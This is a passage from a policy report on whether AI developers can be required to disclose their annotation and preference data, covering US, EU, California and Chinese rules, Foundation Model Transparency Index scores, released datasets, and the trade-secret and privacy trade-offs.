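The federal proposal most relevant to annotation is the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced in December 2023. The bill would have had the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure standards and consider, among other matters, how developers labeled their training data and how valid the labeling process was. That version of the bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025. The TRAIN Act, which senators introduced in July 2025, concerns the use of copyrighted work.

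California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act center on safety frameworks and incident reports, so they add little about annotation.

### China's rules for annotators

China regulates the work of annotation as well as the reporting of it. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 8 requires a company that annotates data while developing such a service to:

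- write clear, specific and workable annotation rules;
- assess the quality of the annotation and check samples for accuracy;
- train the annotators, including in obeying the law, and supervise their work.

Under Article 19, the company must explain its annotation rules, the source, size and types of its training data, and how its algorithms work if government inspectors ask. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. A company that breaks the rules can face penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws don't apply, the authorities can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

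In China, many companies must submit their annotation rules before any inspection. Services that could influence public opinion must register with the authorities, and the registration form for large language models lists the annotation rules as an attachment. The regulator therefore routinely receives the third of the five levels of disclosure, the document that contains Rule 12.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from 2024, sets out what Chinese authorities expect of annotation. Companies need separate rules for annotation that makes a model more capable and annotation that makes it safer. The safety rules must cover 31 listed risks, which range from discrimination to content that violates "core socialist values". A reviewer must approve every safety annotation. For capability annotation, people check a sample of each batch,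 and the company must discard the whole batch if they find illegal content. Annotators must pass an assessment before they start, and the same person can't both label and review in one task.

The document also tells companies to give annotators enough time for each task. This is a rare official rule about annotators' working conditions, but it is meant to make labels accurate and doesn't mention pay.

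China added a national standard on the security of annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers annotation platforms and tools, rules, annotators and the checking of their work. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, so the binding duties still come from the Interim Measures.

China's rules serve the state's control over content at least as much as product quality. A regulator that reads the annotation instructions can check whether a company has taught its annotators to reject answers the government forbids. Users in China have no right to see those instructions, even to learn why a chatbot won't discuss a subject. China has shown that a government can routinely collect annotation rules, but this is little evidence of whether companies could publish them safely.

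### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Is annotation named? | Who sees the answer? | In what detail? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Yes, in the Template | Everyone | A narrative with no set contents | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU technical documentation | Only in the voluntary form | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Methods and resources, within about 300 words | The same maximum for breaching the underlying duty |
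| California, AB 2013 | Yes, the types of labels | Everyone | A high-level summary | None of its own; probably the Unfair Competition Law |
| China, Interim Measures | Yes, rules, training and checks | Inspectors and the registration authority | The annotation rules themselves | Warning, correction or suspension, plus penalties under other laws |

A company can fall under all of these regimes at once. DeepSeek, for example, publishes an EU summary. It also offers its chatbot to the public in China, so it has presumably given its annotation rules to the Chinese authorities. It could not easily claim that the rules are too secret for any regulator to see, though it could still object to showing them to competitors.

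## How have developers scored on the Foundation Model Transparency Index?

Most developers have scored poorly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). The academic researchers who publish it, led from Stanford, have repeatedly listed data labor among the subjects on which companies disclose least. They have no legal power over the companies, but they ask for facts that neither the EU nor California makes developers publish, such as annotators' pay. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 10 of the 13 companies scored below 50 out of 100. IBM scored 95. It earned its annotation points by reporting that it had acquired no new data from people.

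### How the index works

The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no test of whether a developer has disclosed something about its flagship model. A developer's score is the number of tests it passes. The indicators fall into three domains. Upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labor and computing power. Model indicators cover the model's properties, risks and release. Downstream indicators cover its use and the policies that govern it.

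The way the researchers gather evidence has changed with each edition:

| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the evidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the researchers | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 41 |

Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle any differences by discussion. In 2025 they initially agreed on 89 percent of the scores, up from 85 percent in both earlier editions. The company then sees its marks and can contest them, explain its answers or disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage raised scores by an average of almost 10 points, and that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19.

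For the six companies that submitted no report in 2025, the researchers searched official company documents and had an AI agent run the same search. The agent found information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but only 0.5 of these, on average, were upstream indicators. The six companies' low upstream scores are therefore unlikely to result from a careless search.

### The seven tests on data labor

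The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same indicators, seven of which concerned data labor. The 2025 edition replaced these with fewer, broader indicators. The last column shows the closest 2025 equivalent, judging by the wording.

| Indicator, 2023 and 2024 | What the developer had to disclose | Closest indicator in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of human labor | The phases of data work that involved people | Data acquisition methods |
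| Employment of data laborers | Which organization directly employed them | New human-generated data sources |
| Geographic distribution of data laborers | Where they were | Data laborer practices |
| Wages | What they earned | Data laborer practices |
| Instructions for creating data | The instructions they received | Instructions for data generation |
| Labor protections | What protections they had | Data laborer practices |
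| Third-party partners | Other organizations involved in developing the model | New human-generated data sources, for data vendors only |

The index has always included indicators on "feedback", but these are about complaints and comments from users, not preference data. The original indicators covered whether the developer gave users a way to send feedback, published a summary of it, and summarized inquiries from governments. The 2025 version covers whether there is a way to submit feedback and a summary of the main categories. A developer could meet these criteria without training on users' thumbs-up clicks. If it did train on them, they would fall under a separate indicator on usage data.

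The notes to the 2025 indicator on data acquisition methods mention preference data. A developer that has people choose between its model's answers must report both human annotation and model-generated data as methods. A developer that uses ready-made preference data can report a public dataset instead. The researchers give Alpaca as an example, but that dataset consists of instructions with written answers and contains no comparisons. No indicator covers how many comparisons a developer collected or how often its annotators agreed.

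### What earns the "Data laborer practices" point

To earn this point, a developer must disclose the pay, location and labor protections of the workers behind each of its five largest sources of human-generated data. Pay must be given in dollars or local currency, and location must include every country where at least a quarter of the workers are based. The notes include a sample answer for an imaginary company. Its in-house workers in the United States earn $20 an hour, and its vendor's workers in Kenya earn 15,000 shillings a month and have protections against toxic content.

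Merging three tests into one made the index stricter in one respect. A developer that published wages and locations but nothing on protections would have earned two points in 2024 but none in 2025.

Other changes made the test easier. Developers no longer have to cover every phase of data work, only the top five sources, and they can leave out countries with few workers. They can also earn the point by disclosing that they are "not aware of data laborer practices". Wan and colleagues adopted this approach for several indicators after talking to companies, which often depend on suppliers for this information. The approach has some merit, since the public learns that nobody at the company knows what its annotators earn. But a company that never asked its vendors about pay can earn the point by disclosing that it doesn't know, and so score better on this indicator than one that asked and kept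 the answer confidential.

The merger also reduced the weight of data labor in the total score. Seven of the 100 points directly concerned data labor in 2024, but only about three did in 2025, covering the sources of human-generated data, the instructions, and laborer practices. A developer that fully disclosed its use of annotators might also earn a point in 2025 for describing its data acquisition methods.

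The instructions test is the most demanding rule on preference data in any of the schemes discussed so far, apart from China's confidential filings. To pass, a developer has to disclose the instructions it gives to each source. If it works through a vendor, it has to disclose what it told the vendor. OpenAI, for instance, would have to publish its current equivalent of the InstructGPT guidelines, including any equivalent of Rule 12.

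### Scores by developer

The table shows all 13 companies in the 2025 edition. A dash means the researchers did not score the company that year. The 12 data acquisition indicators now include those on human-generated data, along with others on web crawling, licensed data, user data and synthetic data.

| Developer | Data labor, 2023 (of 7) | Total, 2023 | Total, 2024 | Total, 2025 | Data acquisition, 2025 (of 12) |
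|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | – | 64 | 95 | 12 |
| Writer | – | – | 56 | 72 | 7 |
| AI21 Labs | 0 | 25 | 75 | 66 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 36 | 51 | 46 | 3 |
| Google | 0 | 40 | 47 | 41 | 4 |
| Amazon | 0 | 12 | 41 | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 48 | 49 | 35 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | 2 | 54 | 60 | 31 | 4 |
| Alibaba | – | – | – | 26 | 2 |
| Mistral | – | – | 55 | 18 | 0 |
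| Midjourney | – | – | – | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | – | – | – | 14 | 0 |

In 2023 the ten developers together earned 12 of the 70 points available for data labor. Hugging Face earned six of the 12 for BLOOMZ, a model from an open research collaboration. Stability AI earned one, and Cohere, Inflection, Google, Amazon and AI21 earned none. The average score for data labor was 17 percent, far below the overall average of 37 percent.

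Results on data labor improved in 2024, but because several companies, as Wan and colleagues recall, clarified in their reports that they had used no human labor. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) still listed data labor among the areas where most or all developers had been opaque in both editions.

In 2025 IBM earned all three points on human-generated data. AI21 must have earned at least two, because it missed only one of the 12 data acquisition indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned none. Meta failed the instructions test, which it had passed with Llama 2. It had published a long technical report on Llama 2 but none on Llama 4, the model scored in 2025.

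### Why OpenAI and Anthropic got no points

The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, shows that OpenAI wrote its own report and answered "Not disclosed" to all three questions about human-generated data. When describing how it acquires data in general, OpenAI repeated the sentence about users and "human trainers and researchers" that appears in its system cards and, nearly word for word, in its California statement. The researchers gave no point for this sentence because it did not make the methods clear. OpenAI earned its only point for data acquisition by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it.

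Anthropic got the point for disclosing its acquisition methods because its system card for Claude 4 mentions data-labeling services and paid contractors. It also told the researchers that its human-generated data come from internal teams and various outside vendors. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, it declined to name the vendors, saying further details were proprietary.

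Anthropic came closer to passing on laborer practices. Its standard contract requires crowd-work vendors to meet minimum expectations for workers' wellbeing and to consider a set of best practices. The researchers acknowledged that this was significant information about protections, but they gave Anthropic no point because it had disclosed nothing about pay. Anthropic would have had a good case for a point if protections had still been a separate indicator.

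Anthropic also lost the point for instructions. It had published annotators' instructions in its early research on RLHF, but the researchers could not tell whether it still used them for its main sources of human data. The decision seems right, because developers change the instructions between rounds of collection, so instructions from 2022 are weak evidence of how annotators judged answers for a model released in 2025. But under this decision, developers have to republish their instructions for each new model to keep the point, which few are likely to do.

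### How IBM earned full marks for human data

IBM answered the question on human-generated data in one sentence: "We did not acquire net new human-generated data." It marked the questions on instructions and laborer practices as not applicable. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that the researchers gave IBM all three points.

These points are defensible, because a company with no annotators can't disclose what it pays them and it would be unfair to mark it down for that. The reader also learns whether people were paid to produce data for this model, which OpenAI, Google and Meta do not make clear about their own. IBM disclosed more about the models it used instead of annotators. It named five that generated its synthetic data, including two from Mistral and one from Microsoft, and said that it used the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

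But elsewhere in the same report, IBM listed Scale among the companies from which it licenses data, and said it pays Scale a license fee. This is presumably Scale AI, which the index's notes give as an example of a source of new human-generated data. IBM may have bought a ready-made dataset, which would not count as new under the index's definition, but someone may still have paid people to write or label the examples in it. Because IBM classed the data as licensed, it did not have to report anything about those people. The EU Template leaves the same gap for data that developers buy from vendors.

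A developer can get a perfect score of three points for human data either by publishing its rulebook, vendors and pay rates or by having nothing to publish. Readers have to open the full report to tell which applies.

### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is misleading

The average score fell by 17 points in the 2025 index, from 57.9 to 40.7 (the paper's abstract gives the second figure as 40). Most of that drop comes from a change in which developers were scored, though Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

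The average score of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell from 55 to 49. The four companies first scored in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, and one of them, the partnership behind the open model StarCoder, had come first with 85.

Even the 6-point drop is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers created 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. They also deliberately made points harder to earn. For example, a developer could previously earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for after pre-training.

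The change in who wrote the reports also affected scores. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to write the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, and the rest averaged 25. This is partly because a company can disclose new facts in its report, whereas researchers can only find what is already public. The companies that declined to write a report were probably also more secretive to begin with. To check this, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something necessarily public, such as a change log or the model's weights. Companies that wrote their own reports passed 4.6 of these on average and the others passed 3.5, a much smaller relative gap.

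There are still good reasons to think transparency fell at many companies. Seven of the nine scored lower, though the average obscures this because IBM and Writer gained so much. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had published a year earlier, which changes to the scoring cannot explain. AI21 no longer gave the size of its training data, OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power, and Meta no longer described the instructions for creating data.

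The data labor scores from 2023 and 2025 cannot be used to calculate a trend, because the 2023 index had seven separate indicators for data labor and the 2025 index had three, one of which covers several facts.

### Did the scores change what companies disclosed?

The best evidence that the researchers' requests led companies to disclose more comes from 2024. Companies published previously unavailable information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators, and all eight developers scored in both editions improved. For AI21, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for roughly half of all their points. These companies probably would not have published so much in the same few months, in a format the researchers had designed, if nobody had asked them. Wan and colleagues add that some companies set up internal processes for preparing their reports.

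The average score rose by 21 points, but this may overstate the improvement. In 2023 the researchers relied on their own searches, so some of the increase may have come from companies pointing to documents those searches missed. The companies' gains were also very uneven. AI21 gained 50 points, while OpenAI, which was assessed on GPT-4 both times, gained one.

Ratings have changed companies' behavior in other fields. Bommasani and colleagues cite an audit of three companies' face recognition systems, which found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. In a repeat test a year later, those three had narrowed the gaps considerably, but two companies not in the first audit had gaps about as large as the original ones. On the index, by contrast, the eight developers that had been scored before averaged about 58 in 2024, almost the same as the six newcomers. The request for a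 report may therefore have mattered more than an earlier score. Engineers could also fix the gaps in face recognition without telling competitors anything.

Data labor shows the limits of this pressure. New disclosures in 2024 were concentrated in data labor, computing power and usage policies. But the data labor disclosures that Wan and colleagues describe came from companies explaining that they used no human labor. Such a company can earn points with one sentence, at no risk. A company that employs thousands of people through vendors would earn no more points for disclosing, and could face a dispute in the press over wages.

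Companies were also less willing to take part by 2025. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers contacted submitted reports. In 2025, only 7 of 23 did, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

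That last excuse is hard to reconcile with the results. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, and therefore want to know more about how it was made. IBM treats its score as a selling point. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, an IBM researcher uses the phrase "Here is how the sausage is made" to sum up the company's pitch to customers.

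Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all have large consumer products, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, another edition with the same questions would do little to make OpenAI reveal what its annotators earn, because OpenAI can stay in the middle of the ranking by publishing usage policies and safety tests, which it already does.

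### Objections to the method

All indicators count equally, which leads to some odd weightings. Every company in 2025 earned one point for having terms of use and another for a change log, while a single point covers the pay, location and protections of all a developer's annotators. The researchers partly address this by publishing results for each group of indicators and a full report on each company, so a reader who cares mainly about annotation can ignore the total, though most press coverage and company announcements use it.

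The index also rewards disclosure regardless of what the company discloses. A developer that published very low wages and described its minimal protections would pass the test on laborer practices, while one that paid well but kept its rates secret would fail. Anthropic made a related complaint about licensed data in its 2025 report, writing that naming the sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible", and got no point for that answer. Wan and colleagues treat transparency as a means to other goals, such as accountability and competition, and do not present the score as a measure of good conduct. On that view, a developer deserves the point for publishing poor wages because other people can then object to them, though the index cannot measure whether anyone does.

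The scorers decide whether a disclosure is specific enough to pass, but nobody checks that it is true, and the published method includes no step for confirming it with a vendor or a worker. The scorers also accept only official company sources, on the stated grounds that reports by others, such as the media, could bias the results and may lack official confirmation. This rule is fair to the companies and keeps the scoring consistent, but for data labor it excludes the people best placed to contradict a company. If an annotator in Nairobi told a reporter that her vendor had ignored the wellbeing standards in its contract, Anthropic's score would not change.

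The researchers disclose their own ties to developers at length. Stanford's center has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer, and says that these did not affect the scoring. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. He left the project at that point, after the scores were final, and a colleague reviewed his work. None of this suggests that the researchers favored IBM, and its answers are public, so anyone can score them again.

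### What a 2026 edition might find

The index does not appear to have a 2026 edition yet. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the December 2025 paper. The scores therefore describe the flagship models companies chose in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and predate nearly all the EU summaries and California statements.

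Wan and colleagues designed the new data indicators to match the categories in the EU Template and expected the legal duty to raise scores from 2026. It should raise scores on some indicators. In their EU summaries, for example, Meta names Facebook and Instagram as sources of user data, and OpenAI names three of the models that produced its synthetic data.

The EU summaries will probably do very little to raise developers' annotation scores. The summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta omit the information needed to pass the tests on laborer practices and instructions. OpenAI's summary mentions vendors and experienced professionals, which might bring the company closer to earning the point for sources of human-generated data, but it would still have to name the vendors.

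## Is mandatory disclosure of preference data feasible?

A law could feasibly require developers to describe their preference data on one page, and probably to publish most of their annotators' instructions. Requiring leading companies to publish the records themselves would be much harder to justify, because the records can contain users' private conversations, as well as answers that competitors could use to train their own models. Defining preference data is a separate problem, because a law limited to human comparisons would miss most of the other judgments now used to train models.

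### What developers have already released

The best-known release is Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless"). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic hired annotators in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, and others through the freelancing site Upwork. When it first vetted the Mechanical Turk workers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80 percent of the data. Anthropic told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but otherwise mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its researchers agreed with the annotators' choices only about 63 percent of the time.

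NVIDIA documented its annotators much more fully. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Scale AI and Translated supplied more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five of them judged each pair of responses and explained their choice in a sentence or two. NVIDIA published the guidelines and a table of the annotators' locations, but not their wages. It described Scale AI's pay only as "fair and competitive", in a passage nearly identical to one in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). It wrote that Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage.

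Volunteers and academics have released preference data too. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote and ranked chatbot answers in dozens of languages. PRISM, an academic project, linked each participant's ratings to a survey about that person. Ai2 released the preference data for its Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, but an AI judge chose most of the preferred answers.

| Dataset | Size | Who judged | License | What is missing |
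|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | US crowd workers and freelancers | MIT | Annotator IDs and strength of preference |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | More than 160,000 messages, many of them ranked | More than 13,000 volunteers | Apache 2.0 | Who most of the volunteers were |
| PRISM, 2024 | About 8,000 conversations with 21 models | 1,500 participants from 75 countries | Creative Commons, noncommercial for the models' text | Participants' names |
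| Tülu 3, 2024 | More than 250,000 pairs for the smallest model | Mainly GPT-4o | Open Data Commons, with other terms for some parts | Little, since few people were involved |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | More than 6,400 annotators | Creative Commons, commercial use allowed | Pay, and prompts on risky subjects |

These releases show that a developer can publish preference data if it plans to do so from the start. NVIDIA took its prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and generated the answers with models whose terms permit commercial reuse, two of them under a contract with Mistral. Annotators had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset would not have included the invented question about hiding a mother's blood pressure tablets. A company with a public chatbot has to train on such questions because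 its users ask them.

None of the five datasets comes from the training of a leading commercial model. When Anthropic released HH-RLHF in 2022, it had no public chatbot, so it had no customer conversations to protect. The datasets are good evidence that describing annotation is practical, but only weak evidence that OpenAI or Google could safely publish the records they use today.

### Trade secrets

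A data breach in March 2026 suggests that companies value this material. Attackers reached Mercor through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), they may have obtained several AI companies' labeling protocols and criteria for selecting data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July, as 茄子 reports. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. A company is unlikely to stop using a major supplier over information it considers worthless, though Meta may have been worried about Mercor's security in general.

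ARI (2025), a US advocacy group, warned that foreign investors could use stakes in American annotation firms to acquire leading labs' trade secrets.

However, much of what the public might want to know about annotation is not a secret of this kind. Knowing how many annotators a company used and which countries they live in would not teach a rival how to train a model. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) holds that a system's error rates cannot raise trade-secret concerns, and argues that society often benefits when companies must disclose more than these. The EU's Template is more cautious and lets developers describe private datasets in general terms, but the judge in the xAI case expected the company to identify its specific secrets.

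Developers have a better case for keeping annotators' instructions secret, because the instructions record what developers have learned about judging answers. Confidentiality agreements may preserve the instructions' legal protection, but if 900 contractors at three vendors have read them, a determined rival can learn their contents by hiring one of those contractors.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) compares this dispute with an older one in computer security, where companies also argued that disclosure would discourage innovation. Transparency increased anyway and does not appear to have crippled the industry. This is encouraging for disclosure in general but less so for disclosure of instructions, because publishing them may only help a company's rivals, without the safety gain that can come from revealing and fixing a security flaw.

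### Copying by competitors

A rival could benefit from training on a developer's published preference records even if they revealed no trade secrets. For example, NVIDIA found that reward models trained on only about 40,000 comparisons from its HelpSteer3-Preference dataset beat the best previously reported scores on two standard tests by about 10 percentage points. The records also contain answers from the developer's own model. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, but this ban would be difficult to enforce once the answers were public.

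A short description carries much less risk, partly because competitors already buy from the same vendors. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that US firms sell training data to Chinese labs. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (The Information). So a Chinese lab would gain little from learning that an American developer uses Mercor.

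But this trade is not a reason to publish the records. Dagher wants the US government to stop the sales, and an official who agreed with him would be unlikely to order companies to release similar data for free.

A law could reduce the risk by delaying the release of records until the developer withdraws the model. By then the records would be less useful for training but would still show what the developer had rewarded.

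### The privacy of annotators and users

The Mercor breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers. Anyone with such a list could try to match the names to annotators in a published dataset. Replacing annotator IDs with random numbers would help, but a colleague might still recognize someone from hundreds of choices and written explanations under one number. Developers could remove the link between records from the same annotator, as Anthropic did in HH-RLHF, but then nobody could tell whether disagreements reflected a consistent minority view or noise. PRISM kept the link with the consent of participants, who knew they were taking part in research.

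Users are harder to protect because they typed their prompts for a different purpose. Anthropic avoided the problem by having annotators write their own prompts. NVIDIA told its annotators to flag real names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details so that it could drop those conversations. But this rule would miss the question about the blood pressure tablets, which contains no such details, even though a neighbor might recognize the family if the user had added a few facts about their town. To publish such records responsibly, a developer would need to get users' specific consent or rewrite their prompts.

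A description avoids nearly all of this. It can report that 40 percent of the prompts came from users without quoting any of them.

### Harmful content in safety data

For the harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked annotators to provoke the model into bad behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and then to choose the more harmful of two answers. Anyone who saw only the choices, without the instructions, would conclude that Anthropic wanted the model to help with crimes. Anthropic released the helpfulness data first and the harmlessness data later.

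Publishing the worst answers of a 2022 model posed a modest risk. Current models can find and exploit real software flaws, so a record of someone successfully misusing a model could contain a working attack. Developers could reasonably withhold such records from the public and report only how many comparisons concerned each sensitive topic, such as weapons, fraud or self-harm.

Publishing instructions can also be risky, since a rule that states exactly where refusals begin could help someone word a request to get around it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that coordinated disclosure of flaws, rather than secrecy, will make AI safe. That is persuasive for flaws a developer can fix, but a developer can't change the chemistry described in an answer about explosives. The developer could publish the general rule against helping with explosives and give the detailed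 version only to the regulator.

### Cost to small developers

Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says that the EU's public summary "inevitably comes with administrative burdens" and takes extra money and staff. One more page about annotation should not add much to that burden. Invoices show how many comparisons a developer bought, the annotation software records who made them, and the instructions already exist as a file. The developer would have to get annotators' pay and location from its vendors, but it could require them to provide this information in their contracts. Reconstructing records of past annotation rounds would cost more, so a law could reasonably start with data collected after it takes effect.

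Many small developers train on public preference datasets and would only need to name and link to them. But two popular ones, UltraFeedback and Nectar, contain preferences from GPT-4, and NVIDIA's researchers note that OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use of such data. A start-up that named one of these datasets might reveal a breach of contract.

A law could also exempt datasets below a certain size, such as 10,000 comparisons. The threshold would have to apply to all of a developer's preference data together, or a large company could avoid disclosure by splitting its data into small batches.

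### Checking that a disclosure is true

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that nobody can tell from a model's answers whether its developer reported annotators' pay accurately. They compare AI disclosure with American food labels, which AI transparency advocates often cite as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The government later stopped checking labels this way, and the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

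Shen and colleagues warn that honest disclosure can expose a company to lawsuits over copyright or privacy, so it may prefer to risk a small fine for saying nothing. They conclude that a disclosure law needs a responsible agency, enough money to enforce it, and penalties proportionate to the violation.

Human annotation is easier to check than most training data, because people outside the company took part in it. A regulator could ask each vendor how many people it supplied and compare the answers with the total the developer disclosed. Annotators could tell the regulator if the published pay was wrong, although many don't know whose model they are training. A law could solve this by requiring a project number on every contract. Annotators could then send that number to the regulator, which would have a record of the client.

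Data that a developer has left out of its disclosure is harder to find. Payments to vendors appear in a company's accounts, so an auditor might notice that a batch of human comparisons was not disclosed. AI feedback involves no annotation vendor or payroll, and if the developer used its own model as the judge, the only evidence may be in its internal logs.

### What counts as preference data?

Technical reports from 2025 show that a duty to disclose "human preference data" would apply very unevenly to recent models. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning with automatic checks and used reward models for more general requests. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes automatic rules, an AI grader that compares answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Of Qwen3's three methods, only the last would clearly fall under the duty.

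Moonshot's Kimi K2 compared its own answers using rubrics, some written by human annotators. People therefore decided what a good answer was, but the model made each comparison. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ai2 paired answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller one and treated the large model's as preferred. The result has the form of preference data, though no person or AI compared the answers.

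NVIDIA's researchers say that tasks such as writing an engaging story still need human feedback, but vendors are preparing for a different mix of human feedback and training environments. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments. 茄子 reports that some researchers expect them to replace human feedback in some cases.

A better legal definition of preference data would be based on its function. It could cover any judgment, or any standard for making judgments, that a developer uses to select, rank or reward a model's outputs in training, whether it comes from a person, a model or a program. This would include comparisons, rubrics, instructions to AI judges and automatic tests. To keep disclosure manageable, developers would describe tests by category instead of listing each one.

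Developers should report each kind of judgment separately, because a single percentage for human input would be misleading. Suppose a model learned from 300,000 human comparisons, 5 million AI comparisons, and 20 million scores that an AI grader gave using 40,000 human-written rubrics. Human comparisons would make up about 1 percent of these judgments, but another 79 percent would be AI scores based on rubrics that people wrote.

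### A one-page disclosure

The form below describes an invented dataset of 300,000 comparisons by 900 annotators. The last field covers the other feedback in the example above.

| Field | Entry | What the public gains | What a competitor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and dates | 300,000 comparisons in six rounds, January to September 2026 | The scale and age of the data | A rough budget, at least $300,000 by Lambert's estimate |
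| Vendors | Vendor A, 500 annotators; B, 300; C, 100 (with their real names) | Companies to question about working conditions | Suppliers that it can probably hire too |
| Annotators' output | The busiest 90 made 45 percent of the comparisons | Whether a few people's tastes dominate | Almost nothing |
| Countries | Kenya 310, Philippines 240, United States 180, India 120, Poland 38, other European countries 12 | Whose judgments shaped the model | Places to recruit |
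| Languages judged | English 870, Polish 41, Maltese fewer than 10 | Whether anyone judged answers in a given language | Hints about the developer's next markets |
| Hourly pay, middle 80 percent | Kenya $3–7, Philippines $4–8, United States $20–60, India $4–9, Poland $11–28 | A check on claims of fair pay | Wages to outbid |
| Agreement | The same choice on 74 percent of 15,000 pairs judged twice, before filtering | How contested the judgments were | A standard for its own annotators |
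| Prompts | 60 percent from annotators, 40 percent from users who consented | Whether strangers read users' chats | Little |
| Instructions | Links to all six versions, with four pages on weapons removed | What the developer wanted, and when it changed its mind | A tested rulebook |
| Other feedback | 5 million AI comparisons; 40,000 rubrics, used for 20 million scores | How much of the judging people did | Part of the training recipe |

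The public would learn more from most fields than a competitor would. The vendors' names are useful even to people with no interest in working conditions, because the choice of vendor can affect the data. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators tended to find one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often found the two about equal. The researchers suspected that the vendors had trained their annotators differently, though the prompts also differed.

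Reporting how many comparisons the busiest annotators made keeps readers from being misled by the average. The 900 annotators made 300,000 comparisons, an average of 333 each, but the busiest 90 made 1,500 each and the others about 200.

A law would have to specify how developers measure agreement, because the published figures are not comparable. Anthropic's 63 percent measures agreement between annotators and its researchers, while the 72.6 percent for InstructGPT measures agreement among annotators. NVIDIA reports 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It calculated that figure after discarding outlying judgments and the pairs on which people disagreed most. When annotators choose between two answers, random clicking would produce 50 percent agreement.

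Disclosing annotators' pay would reveal something about the prices developers pay. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子, so a rival that saw an hourly wage of $40 could guess that the developer pays Mercor about $60 an hour. This might help the rival negotiate, but would not help it build a better model.

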